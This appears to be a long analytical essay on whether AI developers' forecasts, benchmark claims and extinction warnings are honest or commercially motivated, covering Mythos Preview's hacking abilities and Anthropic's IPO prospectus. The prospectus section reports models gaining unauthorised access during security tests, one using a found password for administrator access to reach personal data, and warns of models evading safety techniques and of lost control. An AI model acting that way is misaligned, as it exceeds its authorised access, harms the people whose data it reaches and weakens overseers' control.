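Altman's prediction about agents is harder to grade than the Ledger's verdict implies. He wrote only that it "may" come true, a hedge that protects him whether or not it does. People at many companies were using coding agents by the end of 2025, but there was much less evidence that agents had "materially change[d] the output of companies", as he also expected. Hassabis hedged too, with "hopefully", about the first trials at his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, which later moved the date to the end of 2026.

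OpenAI underestimated how soon AI would make significant discoveries. In November 2025, it expected very small discoveries in 2026 and "more significant" ones in 2028 and beyond. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI had been trying to sound as impressive as possible, it would have predicted more.

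Huang's forecast seemed extravagant in 2024 but no longer does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, the best score jessicata could find at the end of 2025 was 37.2%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2%, though with the help of tools. However, a single new test on which AI does badly would refute the forecast in 2029, and people keep writing new tests.

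### Claims about finished results

Mistakes about what a model has already done are harder to excuse than failed forecasts. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this a "dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature.

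Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar announcement, explained that the model had found only existing solutions, and argued that this was still useful because the papers containing them are very hard to find. It was useful, but finding an existing proof is a different ability from inventing one. Carelessness is a more likely explanation than planned deception, since an expert was bound to notice within hours. Still, employees of a company that was raising money made an error in its favor and published it before asking the one person who would certainly know.

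Weil's 2025 claim was an overstatement, although AI has since repeatedly done what he described. The evidence offered for such claims has also improved. OpenAI's solution to the Millennium problem came with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), so readers didn't have to rely on an employee's description of what the model had done.

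Selective reporting is harder to catch than a false statement, because every published number may be accurate. LMArena runs a public leaderboard on which people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that some large developers could privately test many versions of a model on LMArena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

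Picking the highest of many scores can overstate how good a model is. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical versions, and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. On this scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%, a small difference that can be enough to pass a close rival. Real versions differ, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is a real improvement. LMArena disputed parts of the paper and said it lets every developer test before release.

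Meta went further with Llama 4. It advertised a score that put the model second on LMArena's leaderboard, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the version Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, so this wasn't a plain lie, but anyone who downloaded the model because of its rank got a different version. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have been clearer. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little and used different versions of the model for different tests. Meta's choice resembles the way Presto counted its drive-through orders, though it was far milder.

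### The dispute over Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described its ability to find and exploit software flaws as a "leap". It gave only selected organisations access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so most critics couldn't check the claim.

Some people were suspicious of Anthropic's report on Mythos. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted someone who said it "smells overhyped". This person accepted some of the results, but wanted to know under what conditions Mythos had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Others noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many hacking tests, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made a video about the dangers of Mythos, put the odds that people like him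 had exaggerated at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which owns no shares in Anthropic, did get access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, especially at attacks that require many steps in a row. But the institute tested it on vulnerable networks and, as Quinn reported, could not determine whether it could break into well-defended systems.

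Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) then reviewed the public evidence and separated two abilities that the argument had mixed up, both of which an attacker needs. Finding a flaw means noticing, for example, that a program will write data outside the memory reserved for it. Exploiting it means working out the exact input that turns this mistake into control of the computer.

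The evidence supports Anthropic's claims about exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, so the exact gap between the two models is uncertain.

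Careful people had seen no difference for two reasons. Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the organisations in Project Glasswing received a much stronger one. Several of the tests had also become too easy. If the best possible score is 95% and both models are near it, their scores will barely differ even if one is much better. The gap became clear on newer tests such as ExploitGym, which has 898 real flaws in widely used software. On Cooling Tower, one of the institute's simulated networks, the stronger version completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

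Epoch AI's index isn't wholly independent of Anthropic, which designed and ran one of the four tests that contributed most to the jump. But Epoch AI ran another, and outside researchers created the other two. Anthropic's involvement would be more worrying if only its own test had shown a jump.

The claim about finding flaws is much less certain. Organisations in Project Glasswing praised the model. Mozilla rated it as good as elite security researchers, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. At 21 notable organisations, about 3.6 times as many serious flaws were recorded in May 2026 as the 2025 average.

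But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in free use of its models. If organisations suddenly spend several times as much on searching for flaws, they will find many more even with an older model. Measuring the model's own contribution would require giving old and new models the same budget and the same code, but by June 2026 the best models had already mastered every public test of that kind.

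There is some evidence that older models would have done well. The startup AISLE found that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had shown off, although this is easier once someone has picked out the relevant code. A better test was curl, a data-transfer program whose code many people and several AI tools had already examined. Mythos found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. The test was hard because those tools may have left little to find, but the result suggests that they were already very good.

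Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This can save a security team a lot of time, but most people would take "a leap" to mean more than that.

Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, disagreed with both camps in *Claude Mythos #3*. He thought the model was about as good as expected given its size and the time that had passed, so it didn't break the trend. But he considered developers' renewed ability to make much larger models a kind of break, and he thought hacking ability had now reached a frightening level. His view is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of seven months, because Epoch AI compared models by date and he also accounted for size.

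Anthropic was right about one of the two abilities and may have overstated the other. If its staff privately compared Mythos with older models on equal budgets before the announcement and found a big difference, that second claim was fair. The accusation that the announcement was all hype has held up worse than the announcement itself. Checking such claims can take months. Epoch AI's review appeared on June 11, about two months after the early April announcement and two days after Anthropic had released the next model of the same class.

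### A modest claim and a bolder one

Developers sometimes play down what their AI does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists among its main findings that AI had not significantly sped up the company's AI research as a whole, and that it was automating parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt, Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

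On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

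Both accounts could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need AI's help to keep improving at the old rate. AI would then be a major cause of the gains even though progress had not sped up. Something may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But each statement suited its audience. An interview reaches investors and recruits, who like to hear that AI is improving itself. A safety report reaches regulators and outside experts, and a finding that AI research had sped up could have committed Google to stricter precautions. Kartik's model of lying predicts weaker claims where false ones have worse consequences for the speaker. The safety report's more modest claim fits that prediction, but it was also the more convenient claim for Google to make there. The report's numbers are still better evidence than a remark in an interview, because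 others can ask how Google measured them.

### Being wrong about different things

Sceptics and enthusiasts often disagree because they check different kinds of claims. Forecasters in general have underestimated what AI would be able to do, while company leaders have been roughly right but expected progress too soon. Cautious forecasters also underestimated revenue. Todd is a rare exception, because his forecast that frontier companies would reach $225 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

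Executives have done worst at predicting adoption. Altman's agents, Musk's robotaxis and Hassabis's drug trials all required more than a capable model. Companies have to reorganise work before an agent changes their output. Regulators have to approve cars and drugs, and a car that drives well 99% of the time is not safe enough to drive unsupervised. Developers know their models better than anyone, but they have no similar advantage in predicting how hospitals, cities or other firms will behave.

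Predictions about the wider economy have been accurate mainly when they forecast little change. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. An executive who was right about what models can do may therefore have misled an investor who took the forecast to be about the economy.

Amodei's forecast about code was wrong for September 2025 but much closer to the truth a year later. Being a year early hardly matters to a programmer choosing a career, but a year's delay in revenue could be very expensive for a company that signs contracts for computing power before it has the customers.

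### What hits and misses reveal about motives

An honest forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70% chance should expect three of them not to happen. So one failed prediction doesn't prove that the speaker was dishonest, particularly if they said "may" or "probably".

Executives are also often sincerely optimistic because of who chooses to work at AI companies. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. Their forecasts would then be too high on average even if nobody had adjusted them to please investors. *AI 2027* supports this explanation because it also predicted faster progress than occurred, although it was written partly as a warning and by people who do not run an AI company.

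A long run of misses in one direction is more revealing than a single miss. Honest forecasts should sometimes be too pessimistic, and people who keep missing should become less optimistic. By July 2020, Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars had been failing for years, but he was still more confident about the next few months than that record justified.

The timing of Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis also fits the financial explanation. Ten days after he made it, Tesla announced a sale of shares and convertible notes that raised more than $2 billion. Li found that firms talk most about AI just before they sell shares. But one case is weak evidence, and Musk made similar predictions when Tesla wasn't raising money.

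An accurate forecast does not prove that the forecaster was disinterested. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and an early investor in Anthropic, predicted in mid-2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Gary Marcus called a forecast by Schmidt about mathematics "pure fantasy", but Schmidt turned out to be mostly right. He stood to gain just as much from being believed whether he was right or wrong. Someone who predicts rapid progress whatever the evidence will seem to have good judgment whenever progress is rapid.

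Executives can also help their forecasts come true. A confident prediction attracts money and staff, which speed up the work. Leaders of frontier developers see results months before the public does, so some of their predictions are about things their laboratories have already built. They also control when a model is released, so an executive who has promised investors a breakthrough by the end of the year can keep the promise by releasing the model before its testers have finished.

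## Are warnings of danger a sales pitch?

Most companies play down the dangers of what they sell, but several leaders of frontier developers have said publicly that AI could kill everyone. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Many critics think such warnings are good for business. If so, companies may also be overstating the harm AI could do, to make it sound powerful. But if the warnings are sincere and well founded, dismissing them as marketing could be a far worse mistake than overpaying for shares in an AI company.

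### How fear could pay

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that warning of extinction advertises how powerful AI is. Investors have put enormous sums into AI and want a technology impressive enough to justify them. If AI can wipe out civilization, writes Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He accepts that the risks may be real and doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speaker means them to. He points out that researchers and executives issued much the same warning in March 2023, before investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars more.

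Some critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into threats. He mainly criticised academics and journalists, who he thought were publicising the companies' claims while neglecting duller, more real problems. Critics who apply this argument to AI complain that articles about the end of the world take up space that could have gone to plagiarism or data centres' water use.

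The most common charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes this charge in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, writing that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy burdens on their competitors, including developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase "regulatory capture" about the legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026.

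The blogger Scott Alexander thinks all of these stories are clearly false. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, that experts without a stake are just as worried, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". The journalist Garrison Lovely reasons that if fear served the big technology companies, their chief executives would be spreading it. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Lovely, 2024) finds that most of them do the opposite.

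Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this argument is beside the point. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that we can learn a little from executives' motives about how far to trust the executives, but hardly anything about how a very intelligent machine would behave. They are right, but most people can't judge the technical arguments themselves, and nobody outside the companies can examine the unreleased models. The public has to rely partly on other people's testimony, so it matters whether those people have a financial incentive to sound frightened.

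### Warnings from before the companies existed

Amodei's record is the best evidence that at least one leader didn't invent the danger to sell shares. In October 2013, when he wasn't working in technology, he discussed how to deal with the risk from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with Yudkowsky and others. Alexander links to a 62-page record of the discussion. Amodei joined the AI field the next year and helped found Anthropic much later.

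In July 2017, Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he mainly worked on safety. He was already worried that companies would race each other to build AI and neglect safety, and he hoped they could agree to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert an arms race. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking Hedley how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley's account is right, Brockman, at least, didn't think the coalition would help raise money.

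Sam Altman also warned of the danger early. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he joked that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

These statements show that the people who made them held the belief before they held the shares. They don't show that the belief is correct, because someone who sincerely overestimates AI will tend to overestimate both its benefits and its dangers. We also can't tell from a 2013 statement whether the same person now chooses when and how strongly to repeat it for commercial reasons.

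Up to late 2024, AI leaders' public warnings softened as their companies needed more money, roughly the opposite of what one would expect if fear helped to raise it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns about privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but left out the threat he had written about in 2015. In November 2023 he said he thought "the best world ever" lay ahead. Amodei, whom Lovely considers the most worried of the leaders apart from Musk, published an essay of about 14,000 words in October 2024 on how good life with AI could be. Lovely thinks pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators made the leaders sound more optimistic, though he allows that their opinions may have changed.

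That pattern has since reversed. By autumn 2026, the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI were much more dire, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The timing is consistent with a sales pitch, but it is equally consistent with sincere warnings, because AI had also become far more capable in those months and models had begun breaking into real computer systems. When the money and the capabilities rise together, dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

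### People with less to gain

Another way to check the warnings is to ask people who don't profit from them. In 2024, Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. By Alexander's account, most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

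This is strong evidence that people without shares in AI companies worry too. It is weaker evidence about extinction itself, since the question combined extinction with permanent loss of control, and a respondent may have had only one of them in mind. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer. Academics have interests too, because they need grants and many hope for jobs at the companies. But they don't seem to have been overly enthusiastic about the technology, since AI researchers questioned in December 2024 badly underestimated its progress in mathematics.

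Alexander also cites the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both became prominent campaigners about the danger in 2023. Yann LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Alexander describes Hinton and Bengio as unaffiliated with any major AI company. This is slightly oversimplified, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023, but he left to speak about the danger. LeCun is the only one of the three who runs a large company, and playing down the danger can also suit a person's finances.

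Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused developers of "gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

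Alexander guesses that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. Most of that may be shares he would have earned by staying, since The State of AI reports that he had joined the company only earlier that year. The site says he joined because of the company's reputation for safety, and that he still thought its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

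Resignations like these resemble Spence's costly signals. Giving up shares is easier for someone who expects a catastrophe to make them worthless than for someone who expects to get rich from them, so resigning is fairly good evidence that a person believes the warnings. A resignation can also bring fame and speaking invitations, but these are seldom worth millions of dollars.

However, a resignation is much stronger evidence of the sincerity of the person who resigns than of executives who stay and keep their shares. Remarks that week by colleagues who stayed are more informative about those executives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, while stressing that the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, said that commercial pressure was one reason developers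 were continuing despite the danger. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* treated these remarks as trouble for the share sale. It would be odd to promote the shares by saying that money was making the danger worse.

### What the largest technology companies say

When Lovely wrote, nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, and most had gained a great deal from the AI boom. Of their leaders at the time, only Elon Musk had said explicitly that AI could end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

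Some executives at Microsoft and Google, however, have acknowledged the danger. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Sundar Pichai of Google told an interviewer that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. Lovely describes Satya Nadella of Microsoft as dismissing the worry, but a reader replied with an interview in which Nadella said "runaway AI" would be a real problem if it happened. Most of these leaders still talk mainly about benefits.

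Zuckerberg seems to have thought such warnings were bad for business as early as 2014. Lovely recounts, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone them down. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

This rules out a plot by the whole technology industry but not a strategy by one or two companies, because firms compete in different ways. Meta and Nvidia had large businesses that regulation could disrupt, whereas Anthropic set out to be known as the careful developer. Another of Lovely's readers made a similar point about open models. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, whose business depends on open-source AI, argued against regulating it, while Microsoft's partner OpenAI argued that the most powerful models shouldn't be open, and both positions suited Microsoft.

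### Does danger attract buyers?

Serazio's argument works much better for some dangers than for others. A model that can break into computers is dangerous because it is good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and security teams want to pay for that skill. *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发* (Long, 2026), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, some critics saw this as a way to show off the model's abilities while citing safety as the reason to hold it back. Later evidence supported much of what Anthropic had claimed about the model, but accurate warnings can also help sell a product.

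A model that resists being shut down or hides what it is doing is harder to sell, because a bank choosing an AI agent to handle payments would regard both as defects. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described the danger of models acting on their own as an operational risk to investors, which could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and less trust from business customers. He also said that safety was central to Anthropic's brand, so the company may benefit from being seen to deal with the problem, even if the problem itself harms its business.

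Serazio's own research also complicates his argument. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they were about enterprising people getting more done, with help on things like book clubs and children's fan letters. If companies believed that fear sold AI to the public, they would probably use it in their advertisements. Investors may respond differently, though nobody has yet measured whether they do. An investor who hears that AI could overpower humanity may also conclude that it could do most paid work.

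There is better evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, and it mostly suggests they don't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured what individuals worry about, so newspapers or legislatures with limited time might still neglect present harms. But Altman's list for Congress in 2023 was almost entirely about present harms, which an executive would be unlikely to list if he were trying to distract lawmakers from them.

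### Rules that bind the company asking for them

The capture charge has a sound economic basis. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but could put a start-up out of business. Rules on misuse can be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, who can't withdraw or monitor a model that others have already copied. Slowing everyone down also helps the leading companies stay ahead. When Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI, a stock commentator quoted by Long summed up the message as a request to let Anthropic stay in front.

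But if this were the plan, we would expect the leading developers to support strict rules. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's SB 1047, which Lovely calls the first real attempt in the United States to impose binding safety rules on advanced AI. Anthropic also opposed it publicly, and later endorsed SB 53, which *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) describes as far weaker. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, some safety campaigners accuse Anthropic of working against enforcement before harm occurs, independent agencies and protections for whistleblowers.

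The same critics accuse Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of falsely claiming that New York's RAISE Act would harm small companies. The act's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That threshold would make the act a poor way to shut out start-ups, and Anthropic seems to have been unenthusiastic about it.

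Anthropic has also promoted a bill of its own. Lansing cites a Politico report that the bill would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the leaked draft stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure passing it would be better than passing nothing.

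So there is little sign that Anthropic uses fear to bring in harsh rules that only it can survive. It seems to want some regulation, preferably light, and to help write it. That can still be regulatory capture, because a firm would be shaping rules to suit itself, and a reputation for caution helps a company get a say in those rules. But on this evidence, the danger to the public is that the rules will be too weak, rather than too heavy as Ng fears.

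### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic risked little by talking about extinction in essays and interviews, as The State of AI points out, but it was legally liable for the statements in its prospectus. In that document, published on October 26, 2026, the company had to describe the danger to people deciding whether to buy its shares.

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's run to about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length is a poor measure of danger, however, since the risk factors for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not generally seen as a threat to humanity, run to 50,400 words.

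The central warning is a single long sentence. Anthropic wrote that people inside the company and elsewhere had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that:

- Its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work or the training of later models.
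- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.
- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

Some of the disclosures were about incidents that had already happened. Four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

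Anthropic's risk factors show which dangers it thought it would be legally risky to leave out, not necessarily what its leaders expect. The threat of a lawsuit gives lawyers a strong reason to add warnings, and to mention incidents that have already occurred, but little reason to tone them down. Buyers can sue if a company hides a danger and the shares fall, while someone who stays away because of an exaggerated warning generally can't. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), which concerned a prospectus that was allegedly too gloomy, the US Supreme Court held that only people who had bought or sold the shares could sue under Rule 10b-5.

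The table compares the prospectus with what Anthropic and its staff have said elsewhere.

| Subject | Elsewhere | To investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Amodei gives odds of 10% to 25%, and Hubinger more than 10% within a decade | People inside and outside the company "have raised" concerns, without odds in the main sentence |
| Paying for safety | Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead | Returns on safety spending are unclear; Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to pay |
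| AI that builds better AI | Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it could bring great benefits but also more risk of losing control | A source of risk, but by Mowshowitz's reading also the core business plan |
| Slowing down | Amodei wants the industry to slow, and rejects a general pause | By Mowshowitz's reading, only together with the rest of the industry |

Anthropic worded its warning about existential risk mildly, even though the law pushes companies to warn too much. The sentence attributes the concern to unnamed people and leaves out Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary technical matter. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Mills, comparing the filing with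 other companies' prospectuses, called its risk factors the wildest in history. Both descriptions are fair, because the text is extreme for a prospectus but milder than Anthropic's usual warnings.

The founders' letter at the front of the filing comes closest to the pitch that Serazio describes. They wrote that building AI means harnessing "cognition itself", and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". That sentence presents the danger as a consequence of the product's power, and investors could read it as a warning or as a sales pitch.

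Anthropic's leaders describe the cost of safety rather differently to the public and to investors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in the month of the share sale, wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. In a September draft of the prospectus, the company told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that safety competed with computing power and staff for limited funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The draft didn't state how much Anthropic spent on safety. Anthropic had said earlier that month that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

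The sharpest contrast concerns recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said this might come soon, with great benefits but also a greater risk of humans losing control. A reader of the essay would think of it mainly as a hazard to prepare for. By Mowshowitz's account, however, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that achieving it was the core of the business plan, and that the company would lose to its rivals otherwise.

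Anthropic added to this passage on November 2, about two and a half weeks before the shares began trading. The Chinese news site Phoenix, in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), reports that the company now thought it might soon reach its own threshold for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of progress. Anthropic based this on internal measurements and its expectations for its next models. It said that no existing model had crossed the threshold, and that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight.

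Sceptics could call that amendment promotion, as Phoenix notes, and its timing fits Li's findings about share offerings. But Anthropic also admitted in the amendment that its research had sped up considerably in the past and that it had been slow to notice. A company that wanted only to impress investors would have left that out.

The essay and the prospectus mostly agree about slowing down. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants governments and companies to control the pace together. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic commits to accepting outside evaluators but leaves the rest to industry-wide action. Anthropic also describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models there as part of staying at the frontier. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down.

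If Anthropic saw extinction mainly as a selling point, it would have had good reason to emphasize it in the prospectus. Instead the company toned it down, which suggests its executives or bankers expected it to put investors off. This is only modest evidence, since lawyers make the language of every prospectus bland, and Mowshowitz is among the more worried commentators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Amodei's essays are also too reassuring, because they open with AI's promise and assert that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

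### Meaning it and profiting from it

Amodei is open about the fact that a reputation for safety helps his company. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and rivals copy those practices to keep up. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Anthropic also told investors that it expected the market to reward safe and trustworthy AI. Since the strategy is meant to benefit Anthropic, evidence that the company profits from its safety image doesn't show that the image is false.

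Belief and profit can also reinforce each other without anyone intending it. Ng describes people who begin with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. They also feel obliged to stick to positions they have taken publicly. Such people would be sincere but still claim more than the evidence supports. The same could happen to people whom investors reward for optimism.

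People in the same company can also have different motives. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, described AI laboratories to Long's readers as a mixture of marketing staff and lawyers, researchers chasing the next model, and "philosopher kings" who truly worry about the future. Marketing staff may welcome a warning that a researcher may have written because it is true. Lovely quotes an employee of a leading developer who had discussed the danger privately with nearly everyone relevant and found that their concern was usually genuine.

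It may be more useful to ask whether a company would give the same warnings if they weren't profitable than to ask whether the warnings are sincere or commercial. The company's words alone can't answer that. Suppose a sincere company would issue a given warning 90% of the time and a cynical one 80% of the time. Someone who starts with even odds that the company is sincere should be only 53% confident of it after hearing the warning. If a sincere company would delay a profitable product half the time and a cynical one only a tenth of the time, seeing a delay should raise that person's confidence from even odds to 83%.

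Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, researchers can test directly whether warnings attract investors, by measuring how its shares move relative to the market in the days after its leaders issue a new one. If fear attracts investors, the shares should tend to rise, at least when the warning contains no other news. Consistent falls would mean that the warnings reduce the leaders' own wealth.

Warnings with dates can also be checked, like boasts. Ortutay reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that AI might be able, within six to 12 months, to direct a swarm of agents that takes over the whole internet. If nothing close to that is possible by September 2027, he will have overstated the danger, or at least how soon it would arrive. If his warnings keep being wrong in the same direction and he doesn't adjust them, they will deserve the same suspicion as Musk's forecasts about self-driving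 cars.

Internal documents would reveal more than either test, because they could show whether executives express the same fears privately as they do to investors, recruits and legislators. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry may produce some. Until then, the most informative evidence is what developers have done when acting on a warning would have cost them revenue or let a rival get ahead.

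## Decisions in which money and safety pulled apart

Since 2023, frontier developers have faced choices in which the more cautious course would have cost them money. Critics say that developers took the less cautious course in several of these cases, mostly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic did the same when it dropped a promise to stop development if its safeguards fell behind. But Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms and held back a model it could have sold, and the Chinese developer Moonshot made its model worse at hacking.

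A company may release a model early because it wants revenue, because it fears that a rival will get ahead, or because its leaders think the model is safe enough. Asking what would have changed the decision can help separate these motives. If every rival stopped, a company that feared its rivals would slow down, but one that wanted revenue would still hurry. Leaders who thought the model was safe enough would release it early even with no investors to please.

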